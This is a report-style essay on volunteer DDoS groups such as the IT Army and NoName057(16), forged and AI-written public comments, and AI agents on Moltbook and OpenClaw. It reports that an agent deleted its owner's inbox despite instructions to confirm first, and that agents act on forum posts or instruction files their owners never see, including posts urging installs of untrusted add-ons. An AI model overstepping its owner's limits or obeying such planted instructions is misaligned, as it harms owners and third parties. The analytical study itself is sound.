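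Some attacks caused real disruption. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that alcohol producers and distributors could not ship products for the May holidays because of a large-scale failure in the system that the IT Army was attacking. Serhii Prokopenko, a Ukrainian official, said in The Record's *How Ukraine’s volunteer hackers have created a ‘coordinated machine’ around low-level attacks* that volunteers had forced Russia to defend itself with resources it would otherwise have used to attack Ukraine. That is plausible, but hard to measure. The number of attacks is also uncertain. Fedorov's ministry said in May 2022 that the IT Army had already attacked about 2,000 Russian "resources", whereas the CyberPeace Institute, a nonprofit in Geneva, attributed at least 92 attacks to it over two years. They may have been counting different things.

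Much of the public record on NoName comes from the group itself. It claimed hundreds of attacks and posted proof that its victims' websites were offline. Such a post can show that a site was down at one moment, but not how long it stayed down or whether the outage harmed anyone.

### What tied each centre to a state

Ukraine set up its group in public. Besides Fedorov's call, the ministry used its Telegram channel to urge followers to attack Russian resources by any cyber means. On 12 March 2022 the government's website listed the IT Army as one of three services the ministry had created. Soesanto also believes that half of the organisation was an in-house team, probably drawn from Ukrainian defence and intelligence personnel, which carried out more complex operations than the volunteers, including a destructive attack on a civilian video platform.

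The government has repeatedly denied controlling the IT Army. But Pia Huesch, an analyst at the British think tank RUSI, told The Record that the government had called on hackers to join, given them instructions and benefited from their work. RUSI's *All Quiet on the Cyber Front* calls the extent of the government's involvement "problematically unclear". Soesanto considers the government's direction of the denial-of-service attacks "pretty clear-cut". The ministry official's account of the curators supports this view, though it does not establish who the curators worked for.

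The links to Ukrainian intelligence have since attracted more attention. In July 2024 a small group called the Cyber Corps appeared on Telegram and claimed that officers of Ukraine's military intelligence service had created it. *The Cyber Corps* (Soesanto, 2026) treats a split inside the IT Army as one of the clues to that connection.

Russia's role in NoName was hidden, and the evidence for it comes mainly from an American indictment. The Justice Department says the group's members included several employees of CISM, an organisation created on the Russian president's orders in 2018, supposedly to keep the internet safe for young people. Prosecutors allege that CISM helped to write DDoSia and that its employees built the network of servers the program relied on. If proven, these allegations would link the group to the state through its staff, software and equipment.

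Europol's *Organised crime online*, by contrast, says the people acting for NoName operate "without formal leadership". That may be true of the volunteers, who held no rank and could stop whenever they liked, but it doesn't fit the group as a whole, because European police identified administrators and alleged ringleaders.

### Operation Eastwood and the group's return

Police moved against NoName between 14 and 17 July 2025 in Operation Eastwood, which Europol and Eurojust coordinated. They disrupted more than 100 servers worldwide and took most of the group's main infrastructure offline. Help Net Security's *Global crackdown hits pro-Russian cybercrime, 100+ systems taken down worldwide* also reports 24 house searches, half of them in Spain, and 13 people questioned. Police arrested one person in France and one in Spain. Germany issued six arrest warrants and Spain one. Two of the wanted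 people were alleged ringleaders living in Russia, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Russian NoName057(16) hacktivist group behind cyberattacks on European infrastructure dismantled*.

The authorities also used a messaging app to warn more than 1,000 supporters, including 15 administrators, that they could be criminally liable. Cybersecurity Help reports 1,100 supporters and 17 administrators, while Europol mentions only "several hundred" people. If 1,000 is right, the warnings reached about a quarter of the estimated 4,000 users.

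American prosecutors had charged only a few of the people who joined the PayPal attack. Warnings cost far less than trials, so police can warn nearly everyone they identify. Volunteers who are warned also learn that they are not as anonymous as they thought, which should make some of them less willing to join next time. However, the figures do not show how many people stopped.

In December 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against Victoria Dubranova, a 33-year-old Ukrainian who had been extradited to the United States earlier that year. She faced up to five years in prison on one count of conspiracy over NoName, and up to 27 years in a second case over her alleged work with CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn. Prosecutors accuse that group of more dangerous attacks, including some on American drinking water systems. Dubranova pleaded not guilty in both cases, and the court scheduled the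 trials for February and April 2026. The State Department offered up to $10 million for information about people associated with NoName.

CSIS judged that Eastwood had been highly disruptive, "at least temporarily". By June 2026 NoName was active again and offering cryptocurrency for attacks on European targets in what it called "Patriotic Online Games" (Fadilpašić, *Russian hackers attack Europe for the Motherland in crypto fueled Great Patriotic*, 2026). Later that year a Czech security company saw a new wave of attacks on Czech targets (Novinky.cz, *Proruští hackeři chtějí ztrestat Česko za podporu Ukrajiny*, 2026). The group boasted of breaking into a boiler plant but did not say where it was or whether anything had stopped working. A pro-Russian group claimed responsibility for an unusually large attack in August on Digdir, Norway's digitalisation agency (Abdullahi, *Pro-Russian Hackers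 Claim Norway's Biggest-Ever Government Cyberattack*, 2026).

NoName's recovery is not very surprising. A group can replace servers, and the alleged ringleaders were in Russia, out of reach of European police.

### When a volunteer takes a direct part in hostilities

The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilians "unless and for such time as" they take a direct part in hostilities. In October 2023 two advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross, Tilman Rodenhäuser and Mauro Vignati, published eight rules for civilian hackers on the organisation's blog (ICRC (2023)). According to Computer Weekly, they warned that cyberattacks on military or civilian targets can amount to direct participation. A volunteer who takes part in one could therefore become a lawful target.

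An act goes that far only if it meets three conditions, which the organisation set out in general guidance in 2009. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction. It must cause that harm directly, or be an integral part of a coordinated military operation that does. Its purpose must be to support one side at the expense of the other.

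Blocking a food delivery website for an hour would normally fail the first condition, but blocking a system that an army needs to move its troops might satisfy it. A volunteer who helped block such a system could not rely on having contributed only a little traffic, because the second condition also covers people whose acts are an integral part of a joint operation. Volunteers whose software fetches its own targets could go from the first kind of attack to the second overnight.

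For somebody in Madrid or Prague, prosecution is a much more realistic danger than a military strike. Civilians who join in hostilities do not have a soldier's immunity from prosecution for fighting. An act that falls short of direct participation may still be a crime. The first of the eight rules forbids directing cyberattacks at civilian objects, which would normally include the pharmacies and shops on the IT Army's lists.

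Rodenhäuser and Vignati also listed four obligations of states, which The Register summarises. A state is responsible for violations by hackers who act under its instruction, direction or control. It must not encourage civilians to break the law of war, must try to prevent violations by hackers on its territory, and must prosecute war crimes and suppress other violations.

This is why it matters whether Ukraine controlled the IT Army or only encouraged it. If the curators worked for the government, Ukraine would be responsible for any violations that volunteers committed on the curators' instructions. If they did not, Ukraine would still have had a duty not to encourage violations. Its ministry had publicly called for attacks on "Russian resources" without limiting them to military ones. A government that asks ordinary people to join attacks, and knows far more about the targets than they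 do, should share responsibility for the result.

Russia would bear at least as much responsibility if CISM's staff really ran NoName. But many of NoName's victims were in countries that are not parties to the war, such as Germany and Sweden, so ordinary criminal law is often the more natural way to deal with its volunteers.

Other governments have duties too, because volunteers attacked Russia from their territory. Soesanto accused the West of a double standard. When Russian nationalists attacked Estonian websites for 22 days in 2007, Western critics blamed Moscow for failing to stop them. In 2022 a cybersecurity conference in Poland gave the IT Army an award. The law of war places the same limits on both sides, although Ukraine's defence against an invasion is a good reason to sympathise with its volunteers.

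Rodenhäuser, D’Cunha and colleagues (2025), in *From hackers to tech companies*, expect civilians to become more directly involved in conflicts as countries adopt "total defence" plans that mobilise all of society. Ukraine, meanwhile, has moved towards a more conventional arrangement. In October 2025 its parliament approved a bill to create a military Cyber Force, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Ukraine’s Future Cyber and Space Forces*.

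### From a list of targets to a goal

DDoSia sends traffic to targets that somebody else has chosen. A personal AI agent can start from a much vaguer instruction from its owner, such as "help Ukraine", and then has to work out what would help. It might find a charity, translate an appeal for refugees or write to a member of parliament, but it might also decide to join an attack. Unlike DDoSia, it could recognise that a proposed target is a hospital and refuse.

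This freedom makes it harder to trace a decision to a person. Investigators who find DDoSia's list of targets can look for whoever wrote it. Agents given only a goal may not need a list, and two agents with the same instruction may choose different targets.

Such a campaign could also be harder to stop. Eastwood interrupted NoName by disabling servers its software depended on. Agents responding to a public post might not need the organisers' servers, though the companies that supply the agents' models could still intervene. The campaign might not fade when people got bored, since an agent can keep working long after its owner has stopped following the news.

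The owner's legal position would also differ. Under the Red Cross guidance of 2009, civilians who are totally unaware of their role in hostilities, such as a driver who does not know that the vehicle is carrying a remote-controlled bomb, keep their protection. A person who installs DDoSia knows that it is for attacking websites, but someone who asked an agent to "help" and left it running overnight may have a much better claim to be like that driver, at least until they learn what it did.

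## Automated comments to public agencies: real crowds and false ones

An agent told to "help the campaign" may choose something lawful, such as writing to a public agency. American agencies usually have to invite public comments before they adopt a rule, and anyone may send one. The crowd behind the comments is real if the people named on them sent them or agreed to them, even if software wrote every word, and false if one organiser made up the names or used them without permission.

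### The net neutrality comments, 2017

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments, a record, on whether to repeal the net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster speeds. An investigation by New York Attorney General Letitia James found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake (Arbel, 2021, Associated Press).

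About 8.5 million of the fake comments came from a campaign for repeal that the broadband industry funded. Large internet providers paid more than $4 million to "lead generators", firms that collect people's contact details for marketing, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021). Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments* reports that the comments used real people's names and personal information without their knowing. James found no evidence that the providers had direct knowledge of the fraud. Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments* says that James secured $4.4 million in penalties and surrendered profits, and names three companies, including Fluent and Opt-Intelligence. The $4.4 million comes to about 50 cents per fake comment, roughly what the providers had paid.

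There were fake comments on the other side too. A single college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million of them, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. That was nearly as many as an industry campaign had submitted, and it happened years before chatbots could have written the comments.

James published these findings in May 2021, more than three years after the Commission repealed the rules. Fake comments outnumbered the roughly four million others by more than four to one.

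### Gas heaters in Southern California

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against new rules on gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have charged manufacturers a fee on each gas appliance and set rising sales targets for electric heat pumps. The district estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives. Before the vote it received more than 20,000 comments opposing them, while most items on its agenda get fewer than ten.

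*AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by Government Technology, traced the comments to CiviClick, a Washington, D.C. company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's main gas utility. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who had paid for the campaign.

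Some of the messages looked odd. In *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, Takemura describes one that thanked Wayne Nastri, the agency's executive officer, for opposing a rule the agency itself had written. Several came from the same CiviClick address under different people's names, though that might be innocent on a platform that sends letters for its users.

Staff contacted 172 of the named senders, and five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a letter, and three said they knew nothing about one.

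The agency was right to say it could not draw a conclusion about the whole batch. Three of the five people who replied denied sending their letters. Even in a random sample, that result would be consistent with anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent of the letters being false. The sample was not random, because people who discover a forged letter may be keener to reply than people who sent a real one. One of the three may also have sent the letter by clicking a button months earlier and then forgotten.

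CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its database. If so, a response from about 4 per cent of them would explain the total. Clevinger also denied that the company had used AI in this campaign, although it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura that this was hard to believe.

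Whether people agreed to the letters sent in their names matters more than whether CiviClick used AI. A forged letter is false regardless of who or what wrote it, but AI can draft a genuine letter if the resident reads and approves it.

It is also unclear how much the comments affected the board's decision. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the comments had almost certainly influenced the board, and Klink, a consultant with an obvious reason to say so, said in a sponsored article that CiviClick had made "the ultimate difference". Almost 40 local governments had also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. Board members cited costs and the capacity of the electricity grid, according to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*, and voted 7–4 to consider weaker options.

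### The Speak4 emails in the Bay Area

Board members of the Bay Area Air District received similar emails through Speak4, another platform that advertises AI, while they were considering several pollution rules. According to Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026), an industry association called the Common Sense Coalition ran the campaign. The emails demanded that the district study the rules' social and economic effects, which the law already required it to do.

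These emails went privately to board members, so other residents could not see them. A watchdog group obtained 85 of them through a public records request, and the San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least 10 carried the names of people who had not agreed to them. One of these people, Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, said, "This was forged. I never wrote the letter."

Ten out of 85 is about 12 per cent, a minimum because it counts only people whose denials the newspaper confirmed. This is stronger evidence than the South Coast check produced, although the campaign was far smaller. The Sierra Club's account comes from an opponent and does not include a response from Speak4.

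The campaign's effect is again uncertain. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reported that the group claimed victory in October after regulators recommended delaying rules that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. A month later, *A Breath of Fresh Air. Bay Area Residents Win Again* (Sierra Club, 2026) claimed victory for the other side, saying residents had kept the rules moving forward.

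Twenty-two elected officials asked the state's Attorney General and four district attorneys to investigate both campaigns, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). ("Astroturf", a brand of artificial grass, is American slang for a fake grassroots campaign.)

### What Senate Bill 1159 forbids

State senator Christopher Cabaldon responded with Senate Bill 1159. It passed its final votes 74–0 in the Assembly and 37–0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), and the governor signed it on 30 September 2026. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) summarises the law as requiring comments at local government meetings to come from "real people, not AI bots".

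The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reproduces, is more permissive than that. It says that an AI system is not a "person" or "member of the public" under seven California laws on matters such as public records, open meetings and environmental review. But people may use AI, including autonomous agents, for their own dealings with an agency, as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person".

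The law also forbids knowingly using AI to make it look as though a real person has contacted an agency. This would cover an organiser who has a model write letters in the names of residents who never agreed, but not one who does the same with an ordinary mailing program. If Clevinger's denial is true, the ban would therefore not have applied to the South Coast comments, though other laws on fraud or impersonation might have. Because the ban covers only people who act knowingly, it would also not reach a client who hires a contractor and asks no questions, as the internet providers may have done in 2017.

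The volume limit applies to each person separately. A resident whose agent files 500 objections in a week would probably exceed it, but 5,000 residents whose agents each file one would not.

### When the residents are real

Cabaldon gave the example of a city of fewer than 10,000 people that receives 20,000 to 50,000 comments two days before a meeting, according to a hearing transcript published by CalMatters. More comments than residents probably means something is wrong, but even a smaller number, all from real residents, could be too many for the city to handle. If 2,000 residents each asked an agent to object to a housing scheme, and a planner needed three minutes to read each letter, reading them all would take one person 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks.

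Sending such a letter takes a resident almost no effort, but the planner who reads it has less time for other letters. One resident's letter does no noticeable harm, but if everyone writes, the office may not read any of the letters properly.

But the agents also help people who seldom had a say. Someone who works nights or struggles with official English may have a good objection but not know which legal grounds the planner can consider. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an official analysis of the bill, acknowledges that AI has made it easier for the public to take part by helping individuals draft comments. Companies that oppose a rule can already hire consultants and lawyers. If agents were banned, companies would keep that advantage and other people would lose a cheap substitute for it.

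There is little evidence yet of a real crowd of this kind. The findings in Senate Bill 1159 cite Britain, where AI platforms have generated objections to planning applications and experts have warned that such systems will overwhelm public agencies. The findings do not name a council or count the objections, so they are evidence that the tools exist, but not that they have overwhelmed any agency. If Klink's and Clevinger's account is accurate, many of the South Coast comments came from real residents who had accepted help with writing, though the batch could easily have included false comments too.

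False crowds may become much harder to recognise. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in Science in January 2026, Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warned that one operator could run many AI personas. Each persona would keep its own identity and memories, vary what it writes and adapt to the people it talks to. Because the personas would appear to agree independently, real people might believe that most others shared the view.

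A false crowd of this kind can also start a real one. In Granovetter's crowd of 100, nobody would act if the person with threshold 0 stayed away, but one invented participant in that person's place would lead the other 99 to act, all of them real and sincere.

### Checks and their price

Most checks on commenters cost genuine participants something, and the people who most need an agent's help often pay the most.

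| Check | What it can catch | Cost to a genuine participant |
|---|---|---|
| Message asking the named person to confirm | Borrowed names, if the contact details are really theirs | A minute, or the whole comment if they miss the message |
| Account on a secure portal | Bulk sending from one source | Registration, which is hardest for people with poor internet access |
| Proof of identity or address | Invented people and many borrowed names | Privacy; it may exclude people who lack documents |
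| Public list of senders | Borrowed names, if people look themselves up | Employers and neighbours can see their views |
| Limit on comments per person | One person sending hundreds under one name | Little, unless many proposals affect them at once |
| Test for AI-written text | Neither crowd reliably, since both may use AI | Suspicion of people who needed help with writing |

South Coast was considering a secure portal, according to Takemura. A website called *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?* lets people search for their names among the comments already sent. Senate Bill 1159 allows agencies to use a tool that checks whether AI is present, but the result would not show whether the named person had agreed.

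Requiring everyone to confirm would be a mistake if silence counted as a denial. Under that rule, South Coast would have kept two of the 172 comments it checked and thrown out 170, some of which were probably genuine. A random sample is fairer and cheaper. If staff telephoned randomly chosen senders until 200 had answered, they could estimate the false share to within about seven percentage points. With 20,000 senders, about 99 in 100 would not have to do anything. People who don't pick up the phone could still skew the result, but far less than in South Coast's check, where 167 of 172 didn't reply.

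Agencies can also give less weight to the number of comments, since a comment period is not a vote. 20,000 letters saying that heat pumps cost too much contain one argument, which staff can assess regardless of who wrote the letters. But this would not satisfy an elected board member, who has good reason to care how many constituents object.

Personal agents create a problem that none of these checks was designed for. Suppose a resident tells an agent to "oppose anything that raises my bills", and it writes to the air district without showing the resident the letter. When the district telephones, the resident may honestly say, as Clewis did, "I never wrote the letter." Staff would record the letter as a forgery, and a scheme for proving whom the agent acts for would show only that it was the resident's agent. If the agent had shown the resident the letter first, the resident could have answered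 the district's question.

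## Moltbook: many people's agents in one public place

A movement that acts through personal agents needs many people who already run one, and a place where those agents can read the same call to action. Both existed by the end of January 2026. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program, and the place was Moltbook. Researchers have since collected millions of the agents' messages. The agents seem to have had little influence on each other, but much of their behavior changed when Moltbook changed its instructions.

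### OpenClaw and its heartbeat

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025. It runs on its owner's computer, and anyone can copy or change its code. According to the news site Krebs on Security (2026), it is most useful when it has complete access to its owner's digital life. It can then manage an inbox and a calendar, run programs, browse the web and send messages through apps such as WhatsApp, often without waiting for a command. Owners can extend it with skills, which are text files of instructions. A public library called ClawHub distributes them.

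Owners can lose control of such an agent. Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab, told hers to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook on 28 January 2026, after having an OpenClaw agent write the site's software. It works like the discussion site Reddit, except that only agents are supposed to post, comment and vote. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent takes part. The owner confirms the agent by email and with a post on X, and the agent installs the Moltbook skill. The skill adds an item to the agent's "heartbeat", a list of recurring tasks that OpenClaw runs every 30 minutes by default. The agent then regularly downloads another file from Moltbook's server and follows the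 steps in it, such as checking the feed and perhaps writing a comment. Moltbook can change that file at any time without the owners seeing the new version.

### How many agents, and how many people

Within days Moltbook had 1.5 million registered agents. But its database was unsecured, and researchers at the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human accounts behind those agents, or one for every 88 (Li, 2026, *The Moltbook Illusion*). *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports that the leak also exposed private messages between agents, tens of thousands of email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Outsiders could post as any agent. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours, until 3 February, and then made every agent log in again.

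The number of registrations kept rising, and *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) includes a homepage screenshot showing more than 2.8 million. Far fewer agents were active. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over the 40 days to 9 March and found that 120,811 accounts had posted. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia count about 185,000 active agents in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026, revised October).

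The number of people who owned these agents is harder to determine. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, nearly all of them to just one agent each, and concluded that there were no "bot farms". That is six times the number of owners in the leak, perhaps partly because Moltbook had grown. But one person can open many X accounts. About 71 per cent of the linked accounts had neither a profile picture nor a description, and the median account had no followers, so there may have been far fewer people than accounts.

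Most agents also soon became inactive. Of those that had posted or commented at least five times, 92.7 per cent had stopped at least two days before the data ended. A call to action in March would not have reached most of the agents that were active in early February.

Both projects survived. Meta bought Moltbook in March, and the forum was still running late in the year. Steinberger joined OpenAI. A foundation now supports OpenClaw, which reached version 2.0 in August.

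### How much people wrote or prompted

Li tried to separate agents that ran by themselves from those whose owners stepped in. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, while prompts from its owner will make the intervals less regular. Li measured this by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li counted the 15.3 per cent that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 per cent that scored above 1 as human-influenced. The other 29.9 per cent were unclear.

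Li used the shutdown to check the method. Agents needed a person's help to log in again, so those with attentive owners should have returned first. Irregular agents did make up 87.7 per cent of those that posted in the first six hours, compared with 36.9 per cent overall.

The percentages are still doubtful, because Moltbook changed the recommended schedule from every four hours to every 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of Li's two-week sample. An agent that posted at every check, for eight days on the old schedule and five on the new one, would score about 1.2 and count as human-influenced, even if its owner never intervened. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents, but the median gap between these agents' actions was under four minutes, which suggests automated scripts rather than people typing.

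Other evidence of human direction does not depend on this score. Four accounts wrote 32 per cent of the comments in one of Li's samples, almost all on a single day. When several of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concluded that one person controlled all four. Some of the agents' apparent culture also came from Moltbook's own instructions, which included a suggestion to share something the agent had "helped your human with today". Before the shutdown, 17.2 per cent of posts used phrases such as "my human".

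### Whether agents took up one another's ideas

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested whether agents influenced each other. The researchers compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. On average, the later posts were no closer in meaning to the post it had commented on than the earlier ones were. The result was much the same when they substituted a random post from the same day. Agents also did not measurably move towards the subjects or style of their own posts that had received the most votes. The most influential accounts changed from day to day, so the forum produced no lasting leaders.

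This test measures what agents wrote, and an agent could follow a suggestion without writing any differently. But other measures also point to weak cooperation. In 85.6 per cent of the threads that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined, no comment received a reply. *Molt Dynamics* (Yee and Sharma, 2026) found that 6.7 per cent of cooperative tasks on the forum succeeded. *Governance by Design* (2026), which proposes institutions for societies of agents, treats that figure as a sign that coordination was detectable but not robust.

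A few accounts did seem to prompt others to act. *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset for detecting coordinated agents, includes three accounts in one community whose comments were followed by other agents' comments on the same post 97 per cent of the time. That does not prove influence, because a busy thread attracts comments anyway. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found that a small number of accounts produced the posts that turned news events into claims about agents as a group. As Freeman argued about human groups, a population without official leaders can still have a few dominant voices.

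The agents also had little reason to cooperate, because Moltbook offered them no reward and no shared task. Agents whose owners all wanted the same result might work together much better.

### Calls to act, add-ons and a shared file

Calls to act were common on Moltbook. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) searched 39,026 posts for terms such as "run", "should" and "how to", and found at least one in 18.4 per cent of them. This test is very broad and would count even advice to read a poem. Replies to these posts were more likely to contain warnings than replies to other posts. Manik and Wang had no data on whether any agent carried out an instruction.

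It is therefore largely unknown whether posts led to action outside the forum. According to Krebs on Security, one agent found a bug in Moltbook's code and posted about it, and others wrote and installed a fix. If so, the agents acted together, but on the forum itself. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 12,470 addresses for the cryptocurrency Ethereum in the messages, and 3,529 of them had a record of transactions, but nothing shows that a post caused anyone to pay.

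Agents also promoted add-ons heavily. Almost half of the 971,325 links in the same collection led to ClawHub, though many looked like spam and the count doesn't show how many agents installed anything. For *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) used a language model to classify 228,684 posts and had an expert review those marked as malicious. These made up 1.48 per cent of the posts, and some urged agents to install untrusted add-ons. An agent that read 100 posts at random would have had about a three-in-four chance of seeing at least one malicious post. Harmful content as a whole made up 18.28 per cent, but most of that was "manipulative" language, which 10a Labs says its method may overcount.

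The best evidence that many agents can change their behaviour together comes from Moltbook's own instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of the instruction files and measured activity before and after six changes. A limit on new agents, introduced on 8 February, cut their average first-day actions from 33 to 4. In about the first week of March, Moltbook added an instruction not to post "just because it's been a while", and daily posts fell by 48 per cent. General advice had much less effect. Agents rarely voted for comments when the files merely recommended it, and when voting became a step in the checklist, the share of comments with a vote rose only from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent.

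These comparisons have no control group. Moltbook's server may have enforced the February limit regardless of what the agents read, and the figures for the March change cover only the four days after it. Even so, a single edit to this file seems to have changed more behaviour than any agent's post did.

### Two routes to acting alike

Many agents could act alike because their owners each choose to join a campaign. Suppose a tenants' group calls for a boycott of a letting agency, and 5,000 people tell their agents to take part. Each owner knows the cause, can ask their agent what it will do and can tell it to stop.

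Agents could also act alike because they adopt the same instruction from a post, an add-on or a file like Moltbook's, without their owners seeing it. The owners may have agreed to let their agents use a forum, but they agreed before the instruction existed. 10a Labs warns that a small number of people could steer many agents this way, often without the owners' knowledge. Some people may not even know they have an agent. Krebs on Security reports that an attacker tampered with an update to Cline, an AI coding assistant, so that it installed OpenClaw on thousands of systems without their owners' consent.

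People can consent only if they know roughly what they are agreeing to and have a chance to refuse. The "hive mind" volunteers of 2010 at least knew what cause they were supporting, but an owner may not if their agent adopts an instruction they haven't seen.

The difference also affects what a large turnout means. A boycott that 5,000 owners choose to join has at least 5,000 supporters, but 5,000 agents following the same file may reflect the opinion of one person. In that case, the electrohippies' claim that only a popular cause could slow a website would not hold.

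The two kinds of campaign would also grow and end differently. Some owners will wait until enough others have joined. Agents that check the same file every half hour can all start within half an hour. They may stop just as quickly if whoever controls the file changes it, whereas nobody could call off 5,000 owners who had each decided to take part.

The two can mix. An owner may tell an agent to "help the boycott", and the agent may then adopt a stranger's plan. The owner has agreed to the aim, and probably to ordinary methods such as writing letters, but not to everything the plan might contain.

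### Whether such a campaign has happened

None of these studies of Moltbook reports a political campaign, boycott or protest that many people joined through their own agents. The agents' manifestos against humanity attracted headlines, but they were only posts. The comments to the South Coast air district came through a company's platform, and the 2026 attack on a software maintainer came from a single agent.

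This doesn't prove that no such campaign has taken place. Most of the detailed research covers Moltbook's first six weeks and relies on public messages, so it would miss a campaign that people organised later or in a private chat group.

### Signals to prevent a stampede

Agents can also cause trouble when their owners want something harmless. In *Levels of Agentic Coordination* (2025), Chopra, a doctoral student at MIT, gives the example of a "digital stampede" in which two million agents all try to buy concert tickets the moment sales open. The site crashes and prices jump, although each agent has a sensible plan.

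Chopra describes four levels of coordination. At the lowest, an agent works alone, using tools such as a ticket site. At the next, it can arrange adjacent seats directly with a friend's agent if both use the same protocol (a set of rules for exchanging messages). A universal protocol would remove that restriction. Even then, thousands of well-organised groups could all choose the same night.

The Ripple Effect Protocol is meant to deal with this last problem. Agents pass small signals about their plans through their owners' networks, so that each can learn what friends of friends are likely to do. If several groups are moving away from Friday, an agent might suggest Tuesday before the rush becomes obvious. Chopra compares this to the phone apps that warned people about exposure to Covid without sharing personal details. The article now describes the protocol as live, but it offers only the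 ticket scenario and no test results. If every agent reacted to the signals the same way, the rush could simply move to Tuesday.

The idea could help a lawful campaign. If 5,000 residents had their agents file objections on a council's website, the agents could spread the filings over a week to avoid taking the site offline. But agents could also use the same signals to find out when enough others were ready to act, which matters to an owner who will join a blockade only if many others do.

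Manik and Wang suggest a simpler safeguard, letting agents warn each other through public replies, reputation scores and lasting identities. Moltbook had all of these in some form, but its voting system did not work well as a warning. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that the ten accounts that posted the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

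## Experiments on how little agents need in order to act together

Moltbook gave its agents no common task, which may be one reason they influenced each other so little. In experiments where agents shared a task, they began acting together far more easily. In one experiment, most of the effect appeared when agents had a list of their teammates' names, and in another a single example of successful cheating was enough.

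### A goal and a list of names

Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated the social network X with 50 agents, all running on the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were campaigners, told to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at first. The other 40 played ordinary users, half of whom shared the campaign's politics. The agents could post, comment, re-share and follow over 50 steps, and the researchers ran each condition ten times.

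In the first condition, the campaigners knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew their teammates' names. In the third, they also stopped every five steps to review their results and propose three ideas each. A separate agent ranked the ideas by how many campaigners had suggested them and sent the top five back to the team. The paper calls this voting, though the campaigners never chose between finished proposals.

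| Measure | Goal only | Names | Names and planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaigners' re-shares that went to each other's posts | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Share of possible links between campaigners that existed | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Share of those links that ran both ways | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Similarity of their posts (1 = identical) | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what they re-shared (1 = identical) | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
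| Share of original posts with the hashtag | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

Orlando and colleagues conclude that knowing one's teammates did nearly as much as deliberating. This holds for how closely the campaigners supported each other, where knowing teammates' names alone produced slightly better results than deliberating on all three measures. It holds less well for what they said, since names account for about two-fifths of the total rise in hashtag use and only a fifth of the rise in similarity.

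The agents' stated reasons suggest why names helped. One wanted to re-share a post because "it has already gained engagement from several teammates". The campaigners could see from the public feed what worked and copy it without holding a meeting.

But besides the names, the second group's instructions said that "Coordination is not optional" and told each agent always to consider what its teammates were doing. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of knowing who your allies are from the effect of an order to help them.

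Even the first group's instructions mentioned an "orchestrated influence campaign", so each agent could guess that it had allies. The agents weren't told who those allies were, but 83 per cent of their re-shares went to fellow campaigners, compared with about 18 per cent if they had picked accounts at random. The hashtag probably helped them recognise each other. A real movement usually provides such cues through a slogan, a visible list of people using it and constant appeals to support one another.

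The researchers also ran a larger simulation with 500 agents, 100 of them campaigners. Links between campaigners were much sparser, partly because each agent had only a 4 per cent chance of acting at any step, but the conditions ranked in a similar order. Campaigners formed a share of 0.028 of all possible links with a goal only, 0.044 with names and 0.048 with planning.

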